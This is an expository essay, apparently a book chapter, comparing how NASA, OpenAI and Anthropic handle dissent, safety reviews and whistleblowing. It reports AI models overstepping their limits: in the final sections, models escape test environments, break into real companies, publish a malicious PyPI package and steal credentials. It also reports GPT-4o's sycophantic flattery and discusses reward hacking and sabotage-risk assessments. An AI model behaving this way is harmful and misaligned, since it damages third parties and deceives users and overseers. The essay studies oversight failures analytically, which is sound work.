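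The objectors seem to have succeeded by a less formal route. According to the investigation, people above the program had to step in, which it called "governance intervention", to get more data analyzed before the final decision. This gave engineers time to test thrusters on the ground and show that nobody could predict how they would behave. Dragon made it easier to listen to the objectors, since NASA could leave Starliner empty without abandoning the crew. Managers in 2003 did not believe they had such an alternative.

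The right to dissent may also have influenced people who never used it. A manager who knows that an engineer can take an objection to the Administrator has a reason to deal with it earlier. DeLoach said at the August briefing that he had been focusing on fighting organizational silence, a phrase often used in discussions of the shuttle accidents. But the evidence does not separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of remembering the 14 astronauts who died in those accidents. According to NASA's 2026 announcement, the safety panel's next annual report still named technical authority as one of the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges.

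### Concerns spoken in the cockpit

At both Columbia and Starliner, people raised their concerns but had trouble getting others to act. A study of airline accidents suggests that this is common. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyzed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents, with 14,128 turns of conversation, to see when crew members raised safety concerns and how others responded. Crew members had spoken up in all but two of the accidents, but this did not prevent a crash or other serious harm.

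The recordings show what people said in real danger, whereas most earlier research relied on surveys and simulations. Noort and colleagues also compared the recordings with a measure of how readily people in different countries accept inequalities of power. This measure and the way crew members responded to concerns both helped explain how much crews spoke up. The researchers therefore recommend working on listening as well as speaking.

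The sample contains only accidents, so it cannot show how often speaking up prevents them. If a first officer notices a mistake and the captain corrects it, the recording never enters such a study. Some of the concerns may also have come too late to prevent the accident. But the result does suggest that complete silence is rare in a cockpit emergency. If silence always led to an accident and speaking up failed only one time in ten, crews would still have to speak up in about 999 of every 1,000 emergencies to produce the study's 99 percent.

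An engineer in an office has more reason to hesitate than a pilot, who can often see the danger and will share the consequences. Rocha had only a blurry video and a guess about the damage. Silence is therefore probably more common in large engineering programs than in cockpits. The study provides some evidence that raising a concern may achieve little, but weaker evidence that people outside cockpits nearly always raise one.

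### Twenty-one months without a label

NASA has another safeguard that does not depend on persuading a manager to listen. Its rules require an independent investigation of any Type A mishap, the most serious category. An event can qualify if it causes more than $2 million in damage or if a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. Starliner had lost control near the station, and *Astronomy* reports that the costs were more than 100 times the financial threshold.

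NASA nevertheless took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The inspector general blames the delay on ambiguous reporting rules, while Isaacman cites concern for the program's reputation. Both may be right, because ambiguous rules give managers more room to choose the label they prefer.

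Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, argued that prompt classification would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. The Debris Assessment Team had a similar problem in 2003, when nobody would say whether the foam strike was in-family or out-of-family. In both cases, a label would have helped determine who handled the anomaly and how seriously they took it, but the label depended on managers who had reasons to prefer the milder one.

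A threshold works best as a safeguard if someone outside the program applies it, or if it leaves no room for judgment. A rule could, for example, require an outside investigation whenever a crewed spacecraft loses control, even briefly. This rule would sometimes trigger investigations of harmless faults, but it would also have triggered one in June 2024, while Wilmore and Williams were still on the station, without an engineer having to file anything. NASA did not appoint its investigators until February 2025.

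Boeing is still fixing Starliner. In September 2026 Isaacman said the capsule should be ready to carry cargo to the station by December, as Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports. NASA does not plan to put astronauts in it again until 2028.

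## OpenAI: a separate safety team, exit agreements and a release that testers doubted

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, does alignment research as well as building and selling AI models. In July 2023 it set up a separate team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Unlike NASA's technical authorities, Superalignment depended for resources on company leaders who also had to supply the rest of OpenAI. The team lasted ten months, and its end drew attention to the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. A year later, the company released a ChatGPT update that had made some of its testers uneasy.

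### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) admitted that the company had no way to control a potentially superintelligent AI. The usual training methods rely on people judging a model's answers, and people cannot reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. A team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on a very large scale. The team would also train some models to misbehave and check whether its methods caught them.

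OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would devote to the problem a fifth of the compute it had secured so far. Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialized chips. The promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute, and it did not specify how much of the compute was for the Superalignment team.

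The schedule was also vague. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and therefore owed the team 20. It could have supplied five units a year, or one unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth. On the second schedule, the team would have had no grounds for complaint if it had received only one unit after a year. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report, the team never learned which kind of schedule the company intended.

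About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that Superalignment got far less than the promised amount of compute through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

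All the sources agreed that the team never received close to 20 percent. That alone does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since even at five units a year the team would have received only about four after ten months. The refused requests are stronger evidence that Superalignment was a low priority. But the sources were anonymous and mostly took the team's side, and Kahn does not report how often leaders refused other teams. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

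### Why Leike left

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. John Schulman, another co-founder, was to take over Leike's responsibilities, according to a Techyes news story.

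Most of Kahn's sources thought the trouble had grown worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, had voted to fire him. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The sources said he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One of them disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

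Superalignment's members had noticed their problem and reported it to people who had the power to fix it but refused. The team had its own leaders and research plan, but these gave it little protection because it did not control its budget. If the promise had included a fixed amount of compute for each quarter, the team would have had a claim to it whoever was on the board. Instead, the team's position depended heavily on one man's standing with his colleagues.

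Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's posts by thanking him and describing their own approach. They wanted rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing and a "very tight feedback loop", with much less emphasis on theories about how to make future models safe. This is reasonable, because researchers can test a method on an existing model but can only guess how it would work on a superintelligence. It might even have justified giving Superalignment less compute. But if OpenAI's leaders thought so, they could have revised the public promise so that the team knew what it could plan for.

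### Safety teams after Superalignment

Other safety staff left as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person, and that only about 16 remained by August. He did not think those who left had coordinated their departures, and described people "individually giving up". This is one former employee's count, but departures like these can remove concerns from an organization in a way that no reporting procedure would catch. If the most worried people leave one at a time, those who stay may agree more easily even though the concerns were never resolved.

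OpenAI kept forming and closing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports that the company closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. A Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor, but it had a broader purpose, which Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July, four days before news that the head of safety systems was also leaving, according to Gizmodo.

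Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had worked on model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. When he left, OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organization would be less independent and find it harder to delay a product.

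Both sides could cite Superalignment's history. Chen could point out that a separate team could not get what it needed, and that people who work with model developers every day may spot a problem while it is still easy to fix. NASA's technical authorities also work beside project managers, but they have their own funding and their own reporting line to the top of the agency. At OpenAI, one executive now has to weigh safety against research progress before a disagreement between the safety and research sides goes any higher.

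The following month, accounts conflicted over whether another OpenAI team, Preparedness, still existed. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team remained, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

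In both accounts, senior people handle separate kinds of risk. The accounts differ mainly over whether those people still make up a team. OpenAI had already described the work as spread across several teams in 2025, which suggests that the change was more gradual than the headlines implied. Constantin worried that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. For example, a model that used its hacking skills to escape human control would concern more than one of OpenAI's specialists. The IPCC had a similar gap in 2007, after it divided sea level among four chapter teams. Jain could prevent such a gap at OpenAI, but only if the specialists tell her about problems that fall partly outside their own subjects.

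Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists more departures from the same period, including Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. The company was preparing to go public and was also losing senior executives in sales and operations. One source told Axios that people saw the executive departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. We can't tell from a list of names how many of the safety staff left over a disagreement.

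Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model that summer after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Altman said that the company had always promised to act if its models' capabilities were advancing faster than its safety work. In September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The merged organization was therefore able to delay a product at least once, but this was only weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, when the case for caution was unusually easy to make.

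Researchers outside OpenAI can disagree with the company more freely than its employees can because they are not part of its hierarchy. OpenAI has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, and says that no single organization can make AGI safe. It also argues that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do the alignment research that requires their best models and a lot of compute. Outsiders therefore often cannot run the experiment that would settle a disagreement with the company.

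### What departing employees had to sign

The people who spoke to Kahn about Superalignment asked him not to name them, some because they feared for their jobs and others because they feared losing their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a separation agreement with a strict non-disparagement clause. Those who signed could lose their equity if they publicly criticized the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. OpenAI told employees that they would also lose it if they refused to sign.

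Kokotajlo refused and, Quartz reported, gave up his equity to be free to criticize the company. Many employees would have lost a great deal of money by doing this, since people at fast-growing technology companies often have much of their wealth in company shares.

Such terms change the earlier calculation, in which a critic gained *G* from a correct objection and lost *L* from a mistaken one. An exit agreement adds a loss, *E*, which a former employee suffers whether the criticism is right or wrong. A purely selfish one would speak only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L* + *E*. If *L* is three times *G*, as before, and *E* is equal to *G*, he would have to be more than 100 percent sure, instead of 75, so he would keep quiet even if he had proof. These numbers are also invented, but *E* was probably much larger than anything an OpenAI employee could gain by issuing a warning.

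Outsiders also could not tell why a former employee stayed silent. A researcher who left OpenAI and said nothing might have been satisfied with its safety work, indifferent to it, or bound by a clause he was not allowed to mention. At CDF, outsiders could at least see that some 200 names were missing from a paper.

The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision on equity and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was correcting its paperwork, and he invited former employees worried about their agreements to contact him. The company later said it had reversed the policy, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*.

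OpenAI deserves credit for never enforcing the clause, but the clause may still have done harm. Former employees could not have known that the company would leave it unused, so it could have deterred them from doing anything that might trigger it. The offer to contact Altman was also flawed, because anyone who wanted to criticize the chief executive's decisions would first have had to identify themselves to him.

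### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI, four of them current employees and seven former. All four current employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

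The letter argues that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share what they know. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower laws offer little protection because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

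The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. A company should not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by taking away vested equity. It should give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. It should support a culture of open criticism and let these employees raise concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

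The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who wrongly decides that the other processes have failed could publish something useful to a competitor or a criminal. To limit this danger, Hilton and colleagues agreed that confidential information should stay confidential where possible, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. They did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate, so a company and a worried employee could easily disagree.

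A week before the letter, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, as VentureBeat noted. The committee meant that safety questions would be considered near the top of the company, but the signatories also wanted employees to be able to raise concerns outside the company, in case its leaders were the problem.

### What California now protects

In 2024 a California State Assembly analysis quoted the letter while discussing SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and a later Assembly analysis calls it "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

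SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The new protections are for "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

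A developer may not use a contract or company policy to prevent covered employees from disclosing certain information, and may not retaliate when they do. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules, which require large developers to publish a safety framework, for example. The employee can take the information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

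The definition of a catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable and material risks that a developer's activities will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

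Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. To use it, a covered employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information points to such a danger or violation. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses.

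The monthly update is a sensible requirement, since feedback seems to encourage reporting in hospitals too. Regular reports to the directors also make it harder for one manager to suppress a concern. But the law cannot ensure that the company investigates well, and colleagues in a small team may be able to guess who wrote an anonymous report from its contents.

If an employee sues, she must show that protected activity probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because employers seldom write down that they are punishing a critic. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the alleged retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

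SB 53 gives the signatories of the 2024 letter part of what they asked for. An employee can now report a danger to the attorney general without first finding an illegal act, if the danger is severe enough. But SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, the public or an independent research organization, and its new provisions do not mention former employees. Protection also depends on a person's job, so an engineer on a product team who discovers a catastrophic risk may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a violation, but it may not help if the company has broken no rule.

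It is too early to know how much employees use these rights. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized information about the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. A low number will be hard to interpret, like a low count of errors in a hospital, because it could mean that employees had few concerns or that they did not report them.

### An update that felt slightly off

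On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains such models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.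 Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

OpenAI then checked the new version in several ways. Automated tests, which the company calls offline evaluations, measured abilities such as math and coding as well as general behavior. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked with the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version.

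The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the pre-release checks.

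OpenAI considered holding the update back because of what it called "subjective flags" from the testers, but decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

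Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collected further explanations from staff members. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system message (the model's standing instructions) that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behavior, said OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users.

### Why good scores proved so little

The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks". The AI newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic to OpenAI, and estimated that the company had hundreds of signals to look at before the release, nearly all of them favorable. Odd behavior is common in new models and hard to pin down, so testers can easily wonder whether they are imagining it. A manager who stopped a release whenever someone had a bad feeling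 about it would release very few models.

But OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy, so even many favorable results were weak evidence that the update was free of it. The A/B test was misleading, because users are likely to approve of a model that flatters them. User approval had also helped train the update, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same standard that had distorted it. Because this error was systematic, testing the update on more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer without correcting it.

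A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading the good results could be. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic. Users like 90 percent of the sound updates and 95 percent of the sycophantic ones. Testers feel uneasy about 10 percent of the sound updates and 40 percent of the sycophantic ones. If the testers are uneasy about an update, the probability that it is sycophantic rises from 10 percent to about 31 percent. If OpenAI then learns that users like the update, the probability should rise slightly, to 32 percent, so the update's popularity gives no reason to discount the testers.

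The testers were also at a disadvantage because they could not say exactly what was wrong. The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had a similar difficulty. A vague concern like this should usually lead to a more specific test. OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it, much as OPERA's members voted on whether to announce their result. Someone could instead have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them and looked for a pattern. With the staff's earlier discussions of sycophancy in mind, they might have found one within days.

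The ability to withdraw the update gave OpenAI one good reason to take more risk than NASA could. It noticed the problem within days and acted quickly. But a rollback cannot undo a decision someone made on a chatbot's bad advice, and the company acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal questions.

### New launch rules

After the rollback, OpenAI changed its rules so that problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and a bad personality can block a launch, as safety problems already could. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative judgments, even when the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to spot checks by its staff, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before the general release. It also said it would describe known limitations when announcing updates, including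 small ones.

The commitment on qualitative judgments deals most directly with the main failure. Under the old process, OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against many good scores. Their unease can now be enough to stop a release. But OpenAI did not say how strong or widely shared it must be, or who decides. A manager facing a deadline could still consider the testers' opinion, as the rules require, and decide it is too weak to justify a delay. A stricter rule could require a written answer to each tester's concern before launch, much as analysts at CMS have to answer their review committee's questions.

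The sycophancy test is a more dependable safeguard, but narrower. It will catch the fault OpenAI now knows about, but the next unexpected fault will again appear first as someone's impression that a model is behaving strangely. California's SB 53 would not have helped the GPT-4o testers much either. Their job was to judge how the model behaved in conversation, so they were probably not covered employees, and flattery falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

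The new rules also apply only to launches, but a model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that the models were escaping their test environments.

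## Anthropic: alignment research in one cohesive team

OpenAI merged its safety staff into its research organization. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, says in its job postings that its researchers already work as "a single cohesive team". The people who look for faults in its models therefore share an employer, code and computers with the people who train them. Anthropic has several ways to bring out disagreement, including an internal red team and outside reviews, and some of the resulting criticism is public. In July 2026 it discovered that its models had been breaking into other organizations' computers for months without anyone at the company noticing.

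### One team with many parts

The phrase is standard text that appears both in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a posting for alignment researchers, and in the posting for Discovery, a team trying to build an AI scientist. It is a claim about all of the company's research, including the alignment group's.

The group divides its work by topic. Some members develop ways to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors, while others work on keeping a model from doing harm even in adversarial conditions. Others assess new models before release and coordinate with outside evaluators. The group also works on defenses against misuse, automating alignment research and the welfare of the models. Members often collaborate with other teams, such as the Frontier Red Team, which Anthropic says tests the full extent of its models' abilities.

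Alignment research overlaps with ordinary model development. Anthropic's *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* advertises a job designing the scores that steer a model's training. The scientist would also study reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and would be expected to make models both more capable and safer. Someone in this job who finds that a score encourages cheating can fix it without persuading another department, but also has a stake in how capable the next model is.

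The alignment posting gives no reporting lines or rules for signing papers or clearing them for publication. The procedure is much clearer for risk reports, which assess the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models and which the company has promised to publish every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose version 3.4 took effect in July, sets out the steps. Specialists draft the report, and other employees are asked to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it.

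The employees' criticism goes to these two people along with the report, then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. This rule is useful because it is meant to ensure that objections reach the top. The most senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch never learned that engineers had advised against it. At least 200 employees also get the unredacted final report, whereas CMS members receive a draft and can comment while the text can still be changed.

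The board and the trust normally hear of a decision after the two executives have made it. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on its risks being small compared with those other companies are creating anyway.

### The stress-testing team

In 2024 Anthropic announced an Alignment Stress-Testing team, a red team whose task was to show by experiment how the company's alignment methods and tests might fail. In a talk that year, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader described it and connected it with a new requirement for internal review in the company's scaling policy (Hubinger, 2024). Members of such a team do not need courage to raise doubts, because doing so is their job. LIGO's blind injections similarly made doubt part of its analysts' job.

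The best public evidence of the team's work comes from a 2025 trial run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk that the company's models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged it very low but not completely negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report internally, and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it externally. Both reviews accepted the estimate but questioned some of the arguments and evidence behind it.

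Anthropic published the report and both reviews together, naming the four authors and the two internal reviewers separately. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism and thought that more discussion might have settled some of the disagreements, but they decided to publish without waiting for consensus. Readers could therefore see who disagreed and why, which they could not learn from the missing names on CDF's ghost paper. Working with the reviewers also led Bowman and colleagues to revise their account of how a model might cause harm, and contributed to changes in training meant to make a model's written reasoning a more accurate guide to what it does.

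The pilot was a fairly easy test because the model was already in use, the report described the risks as they had stood that summer, and both sets of reviewers agreed with the conclusion. The red team was able to publish its doubts about the argument, which is a good sign. But the pilot could not test how the company would treat a red team that rejected the conclusion a week before a planned release.

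The reviewers' independence also matters. In a talk on the project, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, one of the report's authors says the stress-testing team had all the same information, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. METR could request information directly from many parts of the company, but according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it also saw a draft of the internal review while working on its own. The Event Horizon Telescope kept its imaging teams apart until each had recorded an answer. METR could get some of the same benefit by writing down a provisional verdict before reading the internal draft.

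### What outside reviewers found

METR has continued to review Anthropic's assessments, and its criticism has become sharper. In March 2026, it examined a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over how likely the company's alignment assessment was to detect a dangerous tendency if the model had one.

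Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but did not think Anthropic's report had established it.

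The miscounted answer is a small mistake that anyone comparing the summary with the responses could have caught. It matters more as an example of what Hardwig described. An executive who approves such a report relies on the people who summarized the survey, and cannot tell from the summary that a blank response was counted as a no.

The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a fairly light review from October 2026, drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the company's checks before publication. Still, reviewers who know that the company they are reviewing can block publication may soften their criticism without being asked.

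In November METR published the results of a project with far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can do little to judge this disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

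This is a sensible reason, and a safety-minded company might have it even if it had nothing to hide. But the redactions mean that the public, like a physicist outside CMS, must trust an argument about data that only insiders can see. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Such evidence benefits most from additional readers, but very few people will now see it.

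The scaling policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers models that have crossed the policy's main threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there. But the company decides whether its models have crossed the threshold, and METR's doubts about the earlier warning level suggest that such decisions can be disputed. NASA had the same weakness when its own managers decided whether Starliner's loss of control counted as a serious mishap.

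In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also evaluated each other's models. A competitor's testers are unlikely to share all of a developer's habits, and their careers do not depend on the developer's managers. But they may have commercial reasons to find fault, and either company can decline to repeat the exercise.

### Reporting a breach

An employee who thinks the company is breaking its scaling policy can report it by name or anonymously. Anthropic promises a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company must investigate promptly and record its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, whether or not they proved correct, and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

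The same officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy when it is unclear and receives complaints that someone has violated it, so an employee may well be complaining about a decision that the officer approved. The alternative recipient helps with this, as does a rule that reports about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member.

Anthropic has also given up the kind of exit agreement that caused trouble at OpenAI. Its policy rules out non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must let people disclose that the clause exists. In the earlier calculation, this policy removes most of *E*, the penalty a former employee would suffer for speaking, whether right or wrong. Former employees must still keep trade secrets, however, and it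 may be hard to give a convincing warning about a model without revealing some.

AIWI, which studies whistleblowing at AI companies, pointed out that Anthropic's reporting policy as first published covered only breaches of the scaling policy and left other misconduct to separate rules that were not public. In March 2026 Anthropic announced a revised version with more ways to report and a route for informal questions about possible violations. The informal route may be the more valuable addition, because an employee with a vague worry can ask whether something is a breach without accusing anyone.

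Much of what could go wrong would not breach the scaling policy. Under the current version, the public goals in the company's safety roadmap are "not hard commitments", so missing one would probably not count as noncompliance. An engineer who saw strange traffic leaving a test computer might not think of this channel either, since the policy is mostly about risk assessments and who approves them.

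In October 2024 Anthropic listed several lapses from the policy's first year, which is some evidence that it looks for them. One set of evaluations had finished three days late, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that none of the lapses had made its models much less safe. It found them by reviewing its own compliance, however, so they provide little evidence about whether employees use or trust the reporting channel.

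### Break-ins that nobody noticed

The incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 are a harder test. Anthropic regularly gives its models exercises called capture the flag, in which a model must break into a computer on a practice network and retrieve a secret. The models run without some of the usual safeguards so that Anthropic can find out what they can do. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises used in these incidents. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did.

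Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database of production data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the firm's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

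The earliest of these break-ins took place in April. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. By 24 July it had found all three incidents, and it notified the affected organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but the removal had not led anyone to Anthropic.

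Anthropic took about three months to start looking for the problem, then found it in one day. OPERA's physicists likewise took three days to remeasure a fiber that had been loose for years. In both cases, the people responsible already had the evidence but had no particular reason to examine it until something outside prompted them. Anthropic deserves credit for treating a rival's accident as a warning about itself. But US Representative Casar (2026), who wrote to the company twice about the incidents, saw nothing in its answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught them.

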